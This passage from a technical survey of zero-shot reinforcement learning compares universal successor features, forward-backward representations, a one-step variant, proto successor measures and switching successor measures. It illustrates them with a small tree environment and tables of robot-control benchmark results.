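Each map still depends on its policy. Madarasz presents this as a strength, since a map shaped by old goals is useful when a similar goal returns. But the agent's information about its goals is now spread across the reward weights, the maps and the probabilities over maps, which can blur the distinction between world and goal. One of Madarasz's simulations used a rat maze in which experimenters had blocked one of two routes to a goal. The simulated agent found no rewards along the blocked route, inferred that the reward context had changed, and switched to a map that used the other route. It got around the obstacle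 by treating a change in the world as a change in rewards.

### Giving the policy as an input

A library treats its policies as unrelated, so learning one forecast tells the agent nothing about the next. A network that takes the policy as an input can generalize between them. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, started from an older design, a network that takes the task w as an input and returns the optimal action values. They noticed that w does two jobs in that network: it says what the rewards are, and it says which policy the agent will follow. Successor features allow the two to vary separately:

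Q(s,a,w,z) = ψ(s,a,z)·w

Here z identifies a policy and w gives the rewards for evaluating it. Borsa and colleagues describe a policy by a short vector of the reward weights for which it is optimal, so π_z is the best policy for weights z. This works because any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that penalizes every other action. With few features, though, some policies may have no suitable z. In the tree, the four arrival features are enough for all eight deterministic policies.

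The network can compute values that a single SR cannot. Setting z to the training weights and w to those of the second change gives the value of the old policy under the new rewards, which is 0 for the move from 1 to 2. Setting both to the second-change weights gives the value of the new policy, which is 30. The agent can also apply generalized policy improvement over any set of codes z. If the set contains only the new w, the agent depends entirely on the network's generalization. If it contains the codes for the training tasks, the agent is again choosing from a library of policies.

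Borsa and colleagues restate the transfer bound for this case. When z equals the new w, the distance term is zero and only the network's approximation error remains. As in the four-rooms experiment described earlier, the difficulty remains in another form. If the network wrongly predicts what the best policy would do on an unfamiliar task, the resulting loss counts as approximation error.

The errors are likely to be largest where the best policy changes. If the reward at state 5 in the tree stays at 10 while the reward at state 4 rises past 10, the correct forecast for the move from 1 to 2 jumps from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), but a smooth network passes through something like (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). At the switching point, this is harmless for choosing actions, because both end states are worth 10 and so is any mixture of them. But using the same forecast to evaluate that policy under the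 second-change rewards would give 15, when the true answer is either 0 or 30. A network can therefore be good at finding the best action for each task but unreliable at predicting where its policies lead.

### Forward-backward representations

Universal successor features still need someone to choose φ. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed that requirement by learning two functions together. The forward function F(s,a,z) takes a state, an action and a policy code, and returns d numbers. The backward function B(s') takes only a state and also returns d numbers. Let ρ(s') be the share of the training data in state s'. The two functions have to satisfy two conditions for every z:

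M^(π_z)(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)·B(s') ρ(s')

π_z(s) = argmax_a F(s,a,z)·z

The top line says that F and B together predict the visits of policy π_z after action a in state s. The line below it defines the policy. When a reward function r arrives, the agent encodes it as an average over the data:

z_r = E_ρ[ r(s') B(s') ]

It then follows π_z with z = z_r, without planning or further training.

To see why this gives the best policy, multiply the predicted visits by the rewards and add them up. The values of any policy π_z under r come to

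Σ_s' M^(π_z)(s,a,s') r(s') = F(s,a,z)·E_ρ[ r(s') B(s') ] = F(s,a,z)·z_r

For z = z_r, these values are F(s,a,z_r)·z_r, which is what π_z maximizes. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own values, so it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is optimal. Touati and Ollivier proved that this works for every bounded reward function if the two conditions hold exactly.

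They prove that exact solutions exist in finite environments if d exceeds the number of state-action pairs. The tree needs only four dimensions if only the end states have rewards. Suppose the four end states are equally common in the data. Let B(4) be (4, 0, 0, 0), let B(5) be (0, 4, 0, 0), and so on. Then z_r is the list of end rewards. F for the move from 1 to 2 is (1, 0, 0, 0) when the first entry of z is larger than the second, and (0, 1, 0, 0) otherwise, so F·z is the larger of the two rewards. This solution is the same as universal successor features with one feature for each end state.

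Large environments require a much smaller d, so the conditions hold only approximately. Touati and Ollivier show that if the error in F·B is at most ε on average over the data, from every starting point, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, the quantity that F·B approximates averages 10, so a 1% error means ε = 0.1, and the bound allows a loss of 3 times the largest reward. That is 30% of the highest value any policy could reach, which is 10 times the largest reward.

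Compression also loses information about the reward. If r is uncorrelated with every component of B, z_r is zero, and the agent treats the task as though it had no reward. A small d tends to preserve the large-scale layout but blur the details. In a four-room maze with d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. With larger d, the method matched agents trained specifically to reach goals in a robot-arm task and in the video game Ms. Pacman.

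It could also do things that goal-reaching agents cannot, such as go to the nearer of two equally good targets. The code for that task is B(g_1) + B(g_2), the sum of the codes for the two targets. The optimal values for the combined task are not the sum of the optimal values for each target, because the agent can't visit both targets first. The method can handle this because F takes z as an input and need not be linear in it.

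Training uses the greedy updates described earlier, with a random code z in place of real reward weights. The agent can reuse the same recorded moves for any number of codes. Zheng and colleagues question whether this circular procedure converges and how well a low-rank version can work.

### Where the knowledge of the world sits

In the exact solution for the tree, all the information about the paths is in F, even though F takes a goal code as an input. B takes no goal code, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a task-agnostic basis, but in this solution it only labels the end states. B would be the same if state 2 led to 6 and 7 and state 3 led to 4 and 5.

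When d is small, B contains information about the environment. It has to give similar codes to some states, and the best choice of states depends on which ones the agent can easily reach from one another. Touati and Ollivier's plots of a learned B show the walls of a maze as large dents. But B is trained together with F, from the state visits of the policies that the random codes produce, so different codes could lead to a different B. Designers can also build expected goals into B directly. Touati and Ollivier recommend this when the reward will depend on only part of the state, and in Ms. Pacman they gave B only the player's position.

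With one feature for every state and no errors, an observer could recover P from F at a single z, because F takes the first action as an input and so contains the same information as the state-action matrix H. If the forecasts start from states only, like M^π, one policy is not enough, but one policy per action is. Inverting the matrix for "always take action a" gives the transitions for a. In the tree, the policies that always take the lower-numbered and the higher-numbered branch together determine every move. These two policies also let generalized policy improvement solve every task there.

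In a deeper tree with ten successive choices, the agent can still recover all of P from the full matrices of those two policies, but it needs 512 policies to choose correctly by taking the best stored value. Most of a library's memory therefore makes this knowledge usable without adding to what the agent could in principle work out about the environment.

Knowledge stored this way is harder to update when the world changes. Locking the door to state 4 changes one move in P, but in F it makes the forecast for the move from 1 to 2 wrong for every code whose first entry is larger than its second. If the agent draws codes symmetrically, that is half of them. An agent with a library has to correct every stored policy that used the door.

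Conditioning does help with finding errors. An experimenter can fix z, run π_z in the environment and measure the world error for that policy by comparing its actual visits with those predicted by F·B. The experimenter can then try other values of z with the same reward. If one of them earns more reward, the agent had a better policy available and failed to select it.

This happens in practice. Asadulaev and colleagues cite evidence that z_r can be systematically worse than other codes in the same trained model, because errors in F and B steer it to the wrong part of the space. Their remedy leaves F and B unchanged and searches for a better z. It relies on the fact that

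(1 − γ) E[F(s_0,a_0,z)]·B(s,a)

estimates how much more often π_z visits a state-action pair than the data do, where the average is over starting points. Reweighting the observed rewards by this ratio gives an estimate of the return of π_z, and the method adjusts z to increase it, with penalties for moving far from z_r or from behaviour that the data support. It improved on existing methods in tests with simulated robots and long-range navigation. The original agents knew the reward and had a better policy available, so their mistake was in translating one into the other.

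In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) search the codes z of a frozen model for a large collection of policies that behave differently and still perform well, without inferring z from a reward. On hard tasks with rare rewards, this worked far better than searching over the weights of a policy network. The collections stopped improving early in training, well before the model's ability to select a good policy for a new reward levelled off. This suggests that the model can produce a wide range of behaviour before it can reliably match behaviour to goals.

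### The choice of training tasks

One objection to conditioning is that goals remain in the occupancy factor, because each training code stands for a hypothetical reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls such training pseudo reward-free. It classifies the library method, which uses generalized policy improvement, as reward-free because an agent can learn the forecast for a given policy without seeing any reward. That label ignores where the policies came from, and in the experiments of Barreto and colleagues they came from earlier tasks.

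The framework's argument implies a trade-off for methods that guarantee optimality. They must either tie their policies to rewards during training, so that they can look up the right one immediately, or search through their policies when a new reward arrives. In the framework's four-room experiment, adding features to the library without adding policies increased the error from lacking a suitable policy, because the same few policies had to cover a larger space of tasks.

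In theory, the choice of distribution hardly matters. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that the codes only need to cover every direction. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy, so the agent can draw z from the surface of a sphere. Touati and Ollivier soften the choice of action during training, which makes all actions equally likely at z = 0, and they use this code to plot the forecast for the uniform policy. However, according to *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), standard training never covers codes inside the sphere, including z = 0. The forecast at z = 0, the only one in the family that serves no goal, is therefore an extrapolation.

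The task distribution matters a lot when data is limited and networks are finite. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* argues that uniformly random tasks are mostly uninformative. If the feature totals of different policies have covariance matrix Σ, their returns on task z have variance zᵀΣz. Averaged over all z of length 1, this variance is the trace of Σ divided by d, the dimension of z. If the trace stays the same while d rises from 50 to 1,000, the average variance falls by a factor of 20, which makes it harder to tell good policies from bad ones.

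This calculation is weak because it depends on the length of z. Many implementations use a sphere of radius √d, on which the average variance does not shrink. The experiments are more convincing. The paper's method takes random stretches of the recorded data, adds up the discounted features along each, and uses the direction of the total as a training task, so each task rewards something that the data-collecting agent did. Across three simulated robots and several ways of learning features, this improved scores on new tasks by 20% on average. With uniform sampling, performance on two of the robots collapsed when d reached 750, while the new method remained fairly stable. Mixing uniformly random tasks back in made results worse.

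The improvement weakens the separation of world knowledge from goals. The data in these experiments came from an agent that explored in search of novelty, so no earlier task had shaped them. Suppose instead they had come from the earlier agent that reaches state 4 of the tree in only one of 400 episodes, and each training task was the direction of one complete episode. State 4 would then carry a reward in equally few tasks. Old rewards would influence the new agent through the choice of tasks, even though it never saw those rewards. The paper acknowledges that behaviour which is possible but rare in the data may be underrepresented.

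### Whether many goals determine a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that an agent capable of pursuing many goals must have learned how its environment works. The paper compares its result with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper instead derives a world model from a policy and its goals.

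Their agent is a rule that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability on every goal. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and some route from every state to every other. Under these conditions, an observer who sees only which actions the agent picks for which goals can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

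√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the observer can let the agent bet on whether it will reach s' at most k times or more than k times when it repeats action a in state s many times. A competent agent picks the likelier bet. The value of k at which its choice switches shows roughly how probable the transition is.

For a transition with probability one half and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.1 when n is 51. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 gives the same bound when n is 101. Rare transitions are harder to estimate. For a door that opens once in a hundred attempts, a perfect agent with n = 101 gives a bound of 0.014, which is larger than the door's 0.01 probability of opening, so the observer could not be sure that the door ever opens.

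This supports the idea that a family of policies can determine P where a single policy cannot. But the information comes from goals that require several steps, not just from having many goals. Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are optimal for every goal they must reach with their next step. Such an agent has a policy for each of a huge number of goals, yet its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. If an observer has the occupancy matrices as well as the policies, one exact matrix per action is enough to determine P.

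The theorem does not directly cover the agents described above. Universal successor features and forward-backward representations use rewards that add up over visits, which cannot express "first this, then that" or "at most k times" unless the state records what has happened so far. A library that fails on some goals may also violate the competence condition. To meet the theorem's assumptions, the tree would need a move from each end state back to state 1, and even then a locked door that made state 4 unreachable would violate them. However, *General agents contain world models* reports that a version of the method recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the competence condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less restrictive settings.

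Richens and colleagues say that learning such a policy is informationally equivalent to learning a world model. As with H, though, an observer can extract a model that the agent may be unable to use, for instance to pursue a goal outside its training.

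## Fixing the data policy and finding a policy-independent basis

In forward-backward learning, the function F predicts a policy's future visits and also determines its actions, so every training step changes the policy whose visits F must predict. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by learning the visits of a single policy, the one that collected the data. A more radical approach starts from equations that the visits of every policy must satisfy. These equations depend on P but not on any particular policy.

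### The loop between forecast and policy

Proofs that value learning converges usually rely on contraction. An update is a contraction if it reduces the distance between any two estimates to at most γ times what it was, so repeated updates lead to a single answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that forward-backward updates lack this property. Rotating all the vectors in F and B in the same way leaves every product F·B unchanged, so the original and rotated versions predict identical visits. But the policy maximizes F·z, and the code z has not rotated, so the two versions may choose different actions. They may then predict different visits after one update, although the distance between their predictions was zero before it.

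This does not prove that training fails, and Zheng and colleagues leave convergence as an open problem. The rotation's change to B also matters. If B is fixed and invertible, and F has a separate entry for every state, action and code, each code represents a fixed reward. The updates to F·z are then ordinary value iteration, which converges. Problems can arise when B changes during training, so that the same code represents a different reward, or when a network shares parameters across codes.

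To test convergence in practice, they used an environment with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the true visits. They gave the vectors nine dimensions, one per state-action pair, so that their size did not rule out an exact solution. After 100,000 training steps, the squared error in the predicted visits, measured relative to the data frequencies, was still about 0.04. If this is a sum over all 81 entries, as their formula implies, a typical entry is off by about 2% of the average entry. The error is small, but it persisted with other learning rates and network designs, and a five-state ring gave similar results.

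### Why the vectors have to be long

For n state-action pairs, one policy's visits form an n by n matrix. This matrix is invertible, so its rank is n. The product of F and B has rank at most d, the length of their vectors, so it can represent the matrix exactly only if d is at least n. In a continuous environment n is infinite, but Zheng and colleagues used 50 or 128 dimensions in their robot experiments.

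When d is smaller than n, some non-zero reward r has a code of zero, so the agent predicts a value of zero for every action. The true optimal values cannot all be zero, because the Bellman equation would then make r zero too. The error grows in proportion to r, so it can be arbitrarily large, although it is always 100% of the true values.

The four-dimensional solution for the seven-state tree has this limitation. Its B labels only the end states, so a toll of 15 at state 2 gets a code of zero. This does no harm as long as all rewards are at the end states, so how much a small d limits the agent in practice depends on which rewards it will face.

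### Learning only the data policy's visits

The one-step variant makes two changes. F no longer takes a code as input, and the learning target uses the next action recorded in the data instead of the one F would choose. Write β for the behaviour policy. The two functions now have to satisfy

M^β(s,a,s',a') = F_β(s,a)·B_β(s',a') ρ(s',a')

where ρ is again the share of the data at each state-action pair. When a reward arrives, the agent computes z_r = E_ρ[r B_β] and chooses

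π(s) = argmax_a F_β(s,a)·z_r

The product F_β(s,a)·z_r is the value of taking action a once and then following the data policy β. Choosing the action with the highest value is one round of policy iteration. Because β is fixed, the learning target no longer shifts with the agent's choices. However, M^β also has rank n, so the variant needs vectors just as long for an exact fit and has the same kind of blind spot.

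In the three-state environment, the errors of the one-step variant fell to 10^(−7) or less within 40,000 steps. The claim that its errors are 10^5 times smaller rests on such examples. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods have different targets. The one-step variant had to fit a single nine-by-nine matrix, while the original had to use a network to fit a different matrix for every code, so the comparison mainly measures how much easier the new problem is.

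After the second reward change in the tree, an agent with data from a uniform random policy makes the same mistake as the uniform-policy SR and goes to state 3. The method stops after one round. A second round, with visits recomputed for the improved policy, would raise the value of going to state 2 from 15 to 30.

Old rewards can still affect the agent's choices through the data. Suppose the data came from the earlier agent that takes the better training action 95% of the time. After the first reward change, the move from 1 to 2 is worth 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5 and the move from 1 to 3 is worth 19, so the agent chooses wrongly. With uniform data, it would choose correctly. The forecast still depends on a policy, but that policy is now fixed and known. A designer can count how often the data go from 2 to 4 and check the forecast against a single policy.

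### What one step costs in practice

Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on ten domains of simulated robot control. The scores for the first four are average returns, with a maximum of 250 for the reaching arm and 1,000 for the other three. The scores for the last six are success rates in percent.

| Domain | Forward-backward | One-step variant |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 |
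| Cheetah | 271 | 378 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 |
| Reaching arm | 10 | 22 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 |
| Ant in a maze with teleports | 16 | 11 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 |
| Drawer, window and cube | 6 | 8 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 |
| Drawer, window and cube, from images | 13 | 16 |

The one-step variant did better in eight domains. The abstract gives its average gain as 24%, while the main text gives a factor of 1.4 over forward-backward learning. The ten ratios in the table have a median of 1.28 and an average of 1.43, which is raised by high ratios for the four-legged robot and the reaching arm. Against all six competing methods, the variant was best or nearly best in five domains. One competitor scored 619 on the walker, and another moved the cube in 30% of attempts.

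Results are less favourable in small discrete environments. *SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) computed the best possible return exactly and measured how much of the gap between the data policy and the optimal policy each method closed. On the main set of tasks in a grid world, the one-step variant closed 60% of the gap and forward-backward learning closed 93%. In a four-room maze, they closed 18% and 77% respectively. In a taxi task, the one-step variant closed 7%, while forward-backward learning did worse than the data policy.

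The difference probably arises because the walker, cheetah and four-legged robot receive frequent rewards for things like posture and speed, so one improvement to the policy may achieve most of the possible gain. A maze with narrow doorways requires several good choices in a row.

### Equations that every policy satisfies

The alternative is to describe the visits of all policies together. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, and let p_0(s) be the probability of starting in s. Whatever the agent does, its visits to a state must equal its starts there plus its arrivals from elsewhere:

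Σ_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + γ Σ_s',a' P(s|s',a') x(s',a'), with every x(s,a) ≥ 0

These are the Bellman flow equations. To see that each policy selects exactly one solution, write x(s,a) = π(a|s) y(s), where y(s) is the total number of visits to s. The equations become

y(s) = p_0(s) + γ Σ_s' T^π(s',s) y(s')

which has a single solution, the rows of M^π averaged over the starting states. Conversely, any solution gives a policy, π(a|s) = x(s,a)/y(s), at every state the agent visits. The total reward is the sum of x(s,a) r(s,a), which is linear in x. Finding the best policy therefore means maximizing a linear function over a set with flat sides, a linear program.

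In the seven-state tree, write x_12 for the number of times the agent moves from 1 to 2, and so on. With γ = 1 and a start at state 1, the equations are

x_12 + x_13 = 1
x_24 + x_25 = x_12
x_36 + x_37 = x_13

Six unknowns and three equations leave three free dimensions, one for each choice. The probabilities of ending at states 4, 5, 6 and 7 can be any four non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They form a tetrahedron with one corner for each end state. The training policy is the corner for state 6, and the uniform policy is the centre. The old rewards determined which corner the training policy occupied, but they did not affect the tetrahedron.

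Locking the door to state 4 forces x_24 to be zero, which shrinks the tetrahedron to the triangle with corners at 5, 6 and 7. The training policy's point does not move. An agent can therefore tell whether the door is locked if it knows the whole set, but not if it knows only that point.

### Learning a basis for the set

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, turn this description into a learning method. Apart from the condition that visits cannot be negative, the flow equations are linear. Every solution is therefore one fixed solution b plus a weighted sum of fixed directions φ_i:

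M^π = b + w_1^π φ_1 + … + w_d^π φ_d

Only the coefficients w^π depend on the policy. For the end states of the tree, one can take the training policy's point as b:

(0, 0, 1, 0) + w_1 (1, 0, −1, 0) + w_2 (0, 1, −1, 0) + w_3 (0, 0, −1, 1)

Each direction moves visits from state 6 to another end state. The coefficients are (0, 0, 0) for the training policy and (¼, ¼, ¼) for the uniform policy. Any other point would work equally well as b, so using the training policy here does not reintroduce its goals. Locking the door removes the first direction.

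When new rewards arrive, the agent searches for the best coefficients. With the rewards of the second change, the value from state 1 is

20 + 10 w_1 − 20 w_2

The best permitted choice is w = (1, 0, 0), which goes to state 4 and earns 30. The condition on negative visits is needed because w_2 = −5 would otherwise give a value of 120, with minus five visits to state 5 and six to state 6. The method uses gradient steps with a penalty to keep predicted visits non-negative. It then picks the action with the highest value or, if actions are continuous, trains a network to choose them. It needs no further experience in the environment, but it does more computation at this stage than a forward-backward agent, which gets its code from a single average.

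Agarwal and colleagues apply the equations separately to each starting state and action, so the resulting set includes matrices that no single policy produces. In one such matrix, the row for state 1 comes from a policy that moves from state 2 to state 4, while the row for state 2 comes from a policy that moves from state 2 to state 5. These extra matrices do not affect the optimum, because a single policy can be best from every starting state.

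The method learns b and φ from randomly generated policies. Each policy is defined by a number, which is combined with the state to seed a random generator that picks the action, so the same number always gives the same action in the same state. The learner fits the visits of many such policies at once, using a network that supplies the coefficients for each. These policies don't depend on rewards or on the representation, so the method avoids the loop in forward-backward learning.

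The exact basis can be very large. From one starting state, it needs |A| − 1 directions for every state with |A| actions. That makes 3 directions in the tree, but 1,023 in a tree with ten successive binary choices. Tang and colleagues put the full span at 200, 416 and 2,600 dimensions in their three small environments. Agarwal and colleagues used 128 dimensions for simulated robots and say it is unclear how large the basis should be. Random policies also give poor examples of long, purposeful routes.

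In the robot tests, the method had a higher average return than forward-backward learning in all four domains:

| Domain | Forward-backward | Proto successor measures |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 595 | 689 |
| Cheetah | 586 | 626 |
| Four-legged robot | 569 | 619 |
| Point moving through four rooms | 427 | 514 |

In the walker, cheetah and point domains, however, the new method's lead comes from one task out of four. On the walker, it scored 641 at flipping, against 206 for forward-backward learning, but averaged slightly less than forward-backward learning on the other three tasks. These experiments also split each φ into a part for the current state and action and a part for the future state, which narrows the range of visits the basis can express.

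The results do not show whether this method beats the one-step variant. Zheng and colleagues did not test this method, and scores from the two studies are hard to compare because forward-backward learning scored 569 on the four-legged robot in one and 246 in the other.

### Compressing advantages and switching between policies

The method of Tang and colleagues returns to a fixed data policy and asks what to keep when space is limited. To choose an action, an agent needs only its advantage, the value of the action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. Visits that will happen whatever the agent does next cancel out. Tang and colleagues write the advantage as

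A(s,a) = [r(s,a) − r̄(s)] + (γ/(1 − γ)) Σ_i σ_i f_i(s,a) ⟨g_i, r⟩

where r̄(s) is the average immediate reward in s under the data policy. The features f_i describe how the current action changes later visits, and ⟨g_i, r⟩ measures how much the reward depends on that change. The strengths σ_i run from largest to smallest. The method computes the immediate part exactly and keeps only the first k terms of the sum.

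For rewards of size 1, the resulting error is at most γσ_(k+1)/(1 − γ), averaged over the data policy's visits. A designer can use this bound to tell how much error a given amount of compression can cause, which the result on arbitrarily large errors does not show. But the advantages are still those of the data policy. In the tree with uniform data, after the second change, they are −2.5 for going to state 2 and +2.5 for going to state 3, so even the uncompressed version chooses wrongly. Tang and colleagues describe their scope as reusing a fixed policy's knowledge for new rewards, "not policy-independent optimal control". They prove that the features remain useful after small policy changes and leave larger ones open.

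On held-out tasks in the three small environments, their method closed 87%, 64% and 30% of the gap to the optimal policy, more than any competitor. But forward-backward learning did better on the main tasks in the grid world and the four-room maze. In the main continuous-control comparison, their scores for the seven older methods are identical to those of Zheng and colleagues, so only the new method's scores are new evidence. They retrained every method for a further test on held-out continuous-control tasks. Their method had the highest average score in each of the four domains, but its leads were smaller than the variation between runs.

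Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, object to a different feature of these methods. They argue that one compact representation of all long-run visits may be too restrictive in complex environments, and that such forecasts are probably most reliable over short distances. They also note that proto successor measures need a codebook of policies. Their alternative combines forecasts: the agent follows one policy until it reaches a subgoal g and then switches to another. If σ is the first policy and π the second, the visits from s are

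M^σ(s,·) + [M^σ(s,g)/M^σ(g,g)] (M^π(g,·) − M^σ(g,·))

The fraction is the discounted chance of reaching g under σ. The rest of the formula replaces what σ would earn from g with what π would earn from there. Suppose σ goes from state 1 to 2 to 5, while π goes from 1 to 3 but would go to 4 if it started at 2. After the second reward change, σ earns 0 from state 1 and π earns 20. Following σ to state 2 and then switching to π earns 0 + 1 × (30 − 0) = 30, which the agent can calculate without learning a new forecast.

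Their full algorithm learns one policy that selects subgoals and another that pursues them. They report that it improves on methods without subgoals and matches the best subgoal methods on tasks where the goal is to reach a place. This lets an agent do more with a library, but the library still depends on its policies because each forecast in the formula is specific to a policy.

### What the data leave out

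The flow equations are independent of the policy, but a basis learned from data can depend on the policy that collected the data. If the earlier agent never tried the door to state 4, the data are the same whether the door is open or locked. Agarwal and colleagues restrict their random policies to actions that the data support, so the learner has no evidence for the direction that leads to state 4. If old rewards kept the earlier agent away from the door, they again affect what the new agent knows.

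The grid-world tests of proto successor measures avoided this problem by starting the agent in every part of the grid and choosing its actions at random. For robots, Agarwal and colleagues used data from an agent that sought novelty, and they left the effect of coverage to future work. Zheng and colleagues compared datasets for two ant mazes. Data from highly suboptimal exploration lowered the scores of both forward-backward learning and the one-step variant. Thinner coverage of low-reward regions made little difference. They attribute this to the successful routes still being in the data.

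Broad exploration also spends effort on states that may never matter. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* applies forward-backward learning to tasks with several competing objectives, such as finding valuable treasure in few steps. The plain method did poorly, probably because exploration without rewards did not concentrate on the states that mattered. The paper then drew the exploration codes from weighted combinations of the actual objectives and added a loss based on observed rewards. These changes raised performance well above that of earlier methods, but the parts of the environment the agent learned about then depended partly on the objectives.
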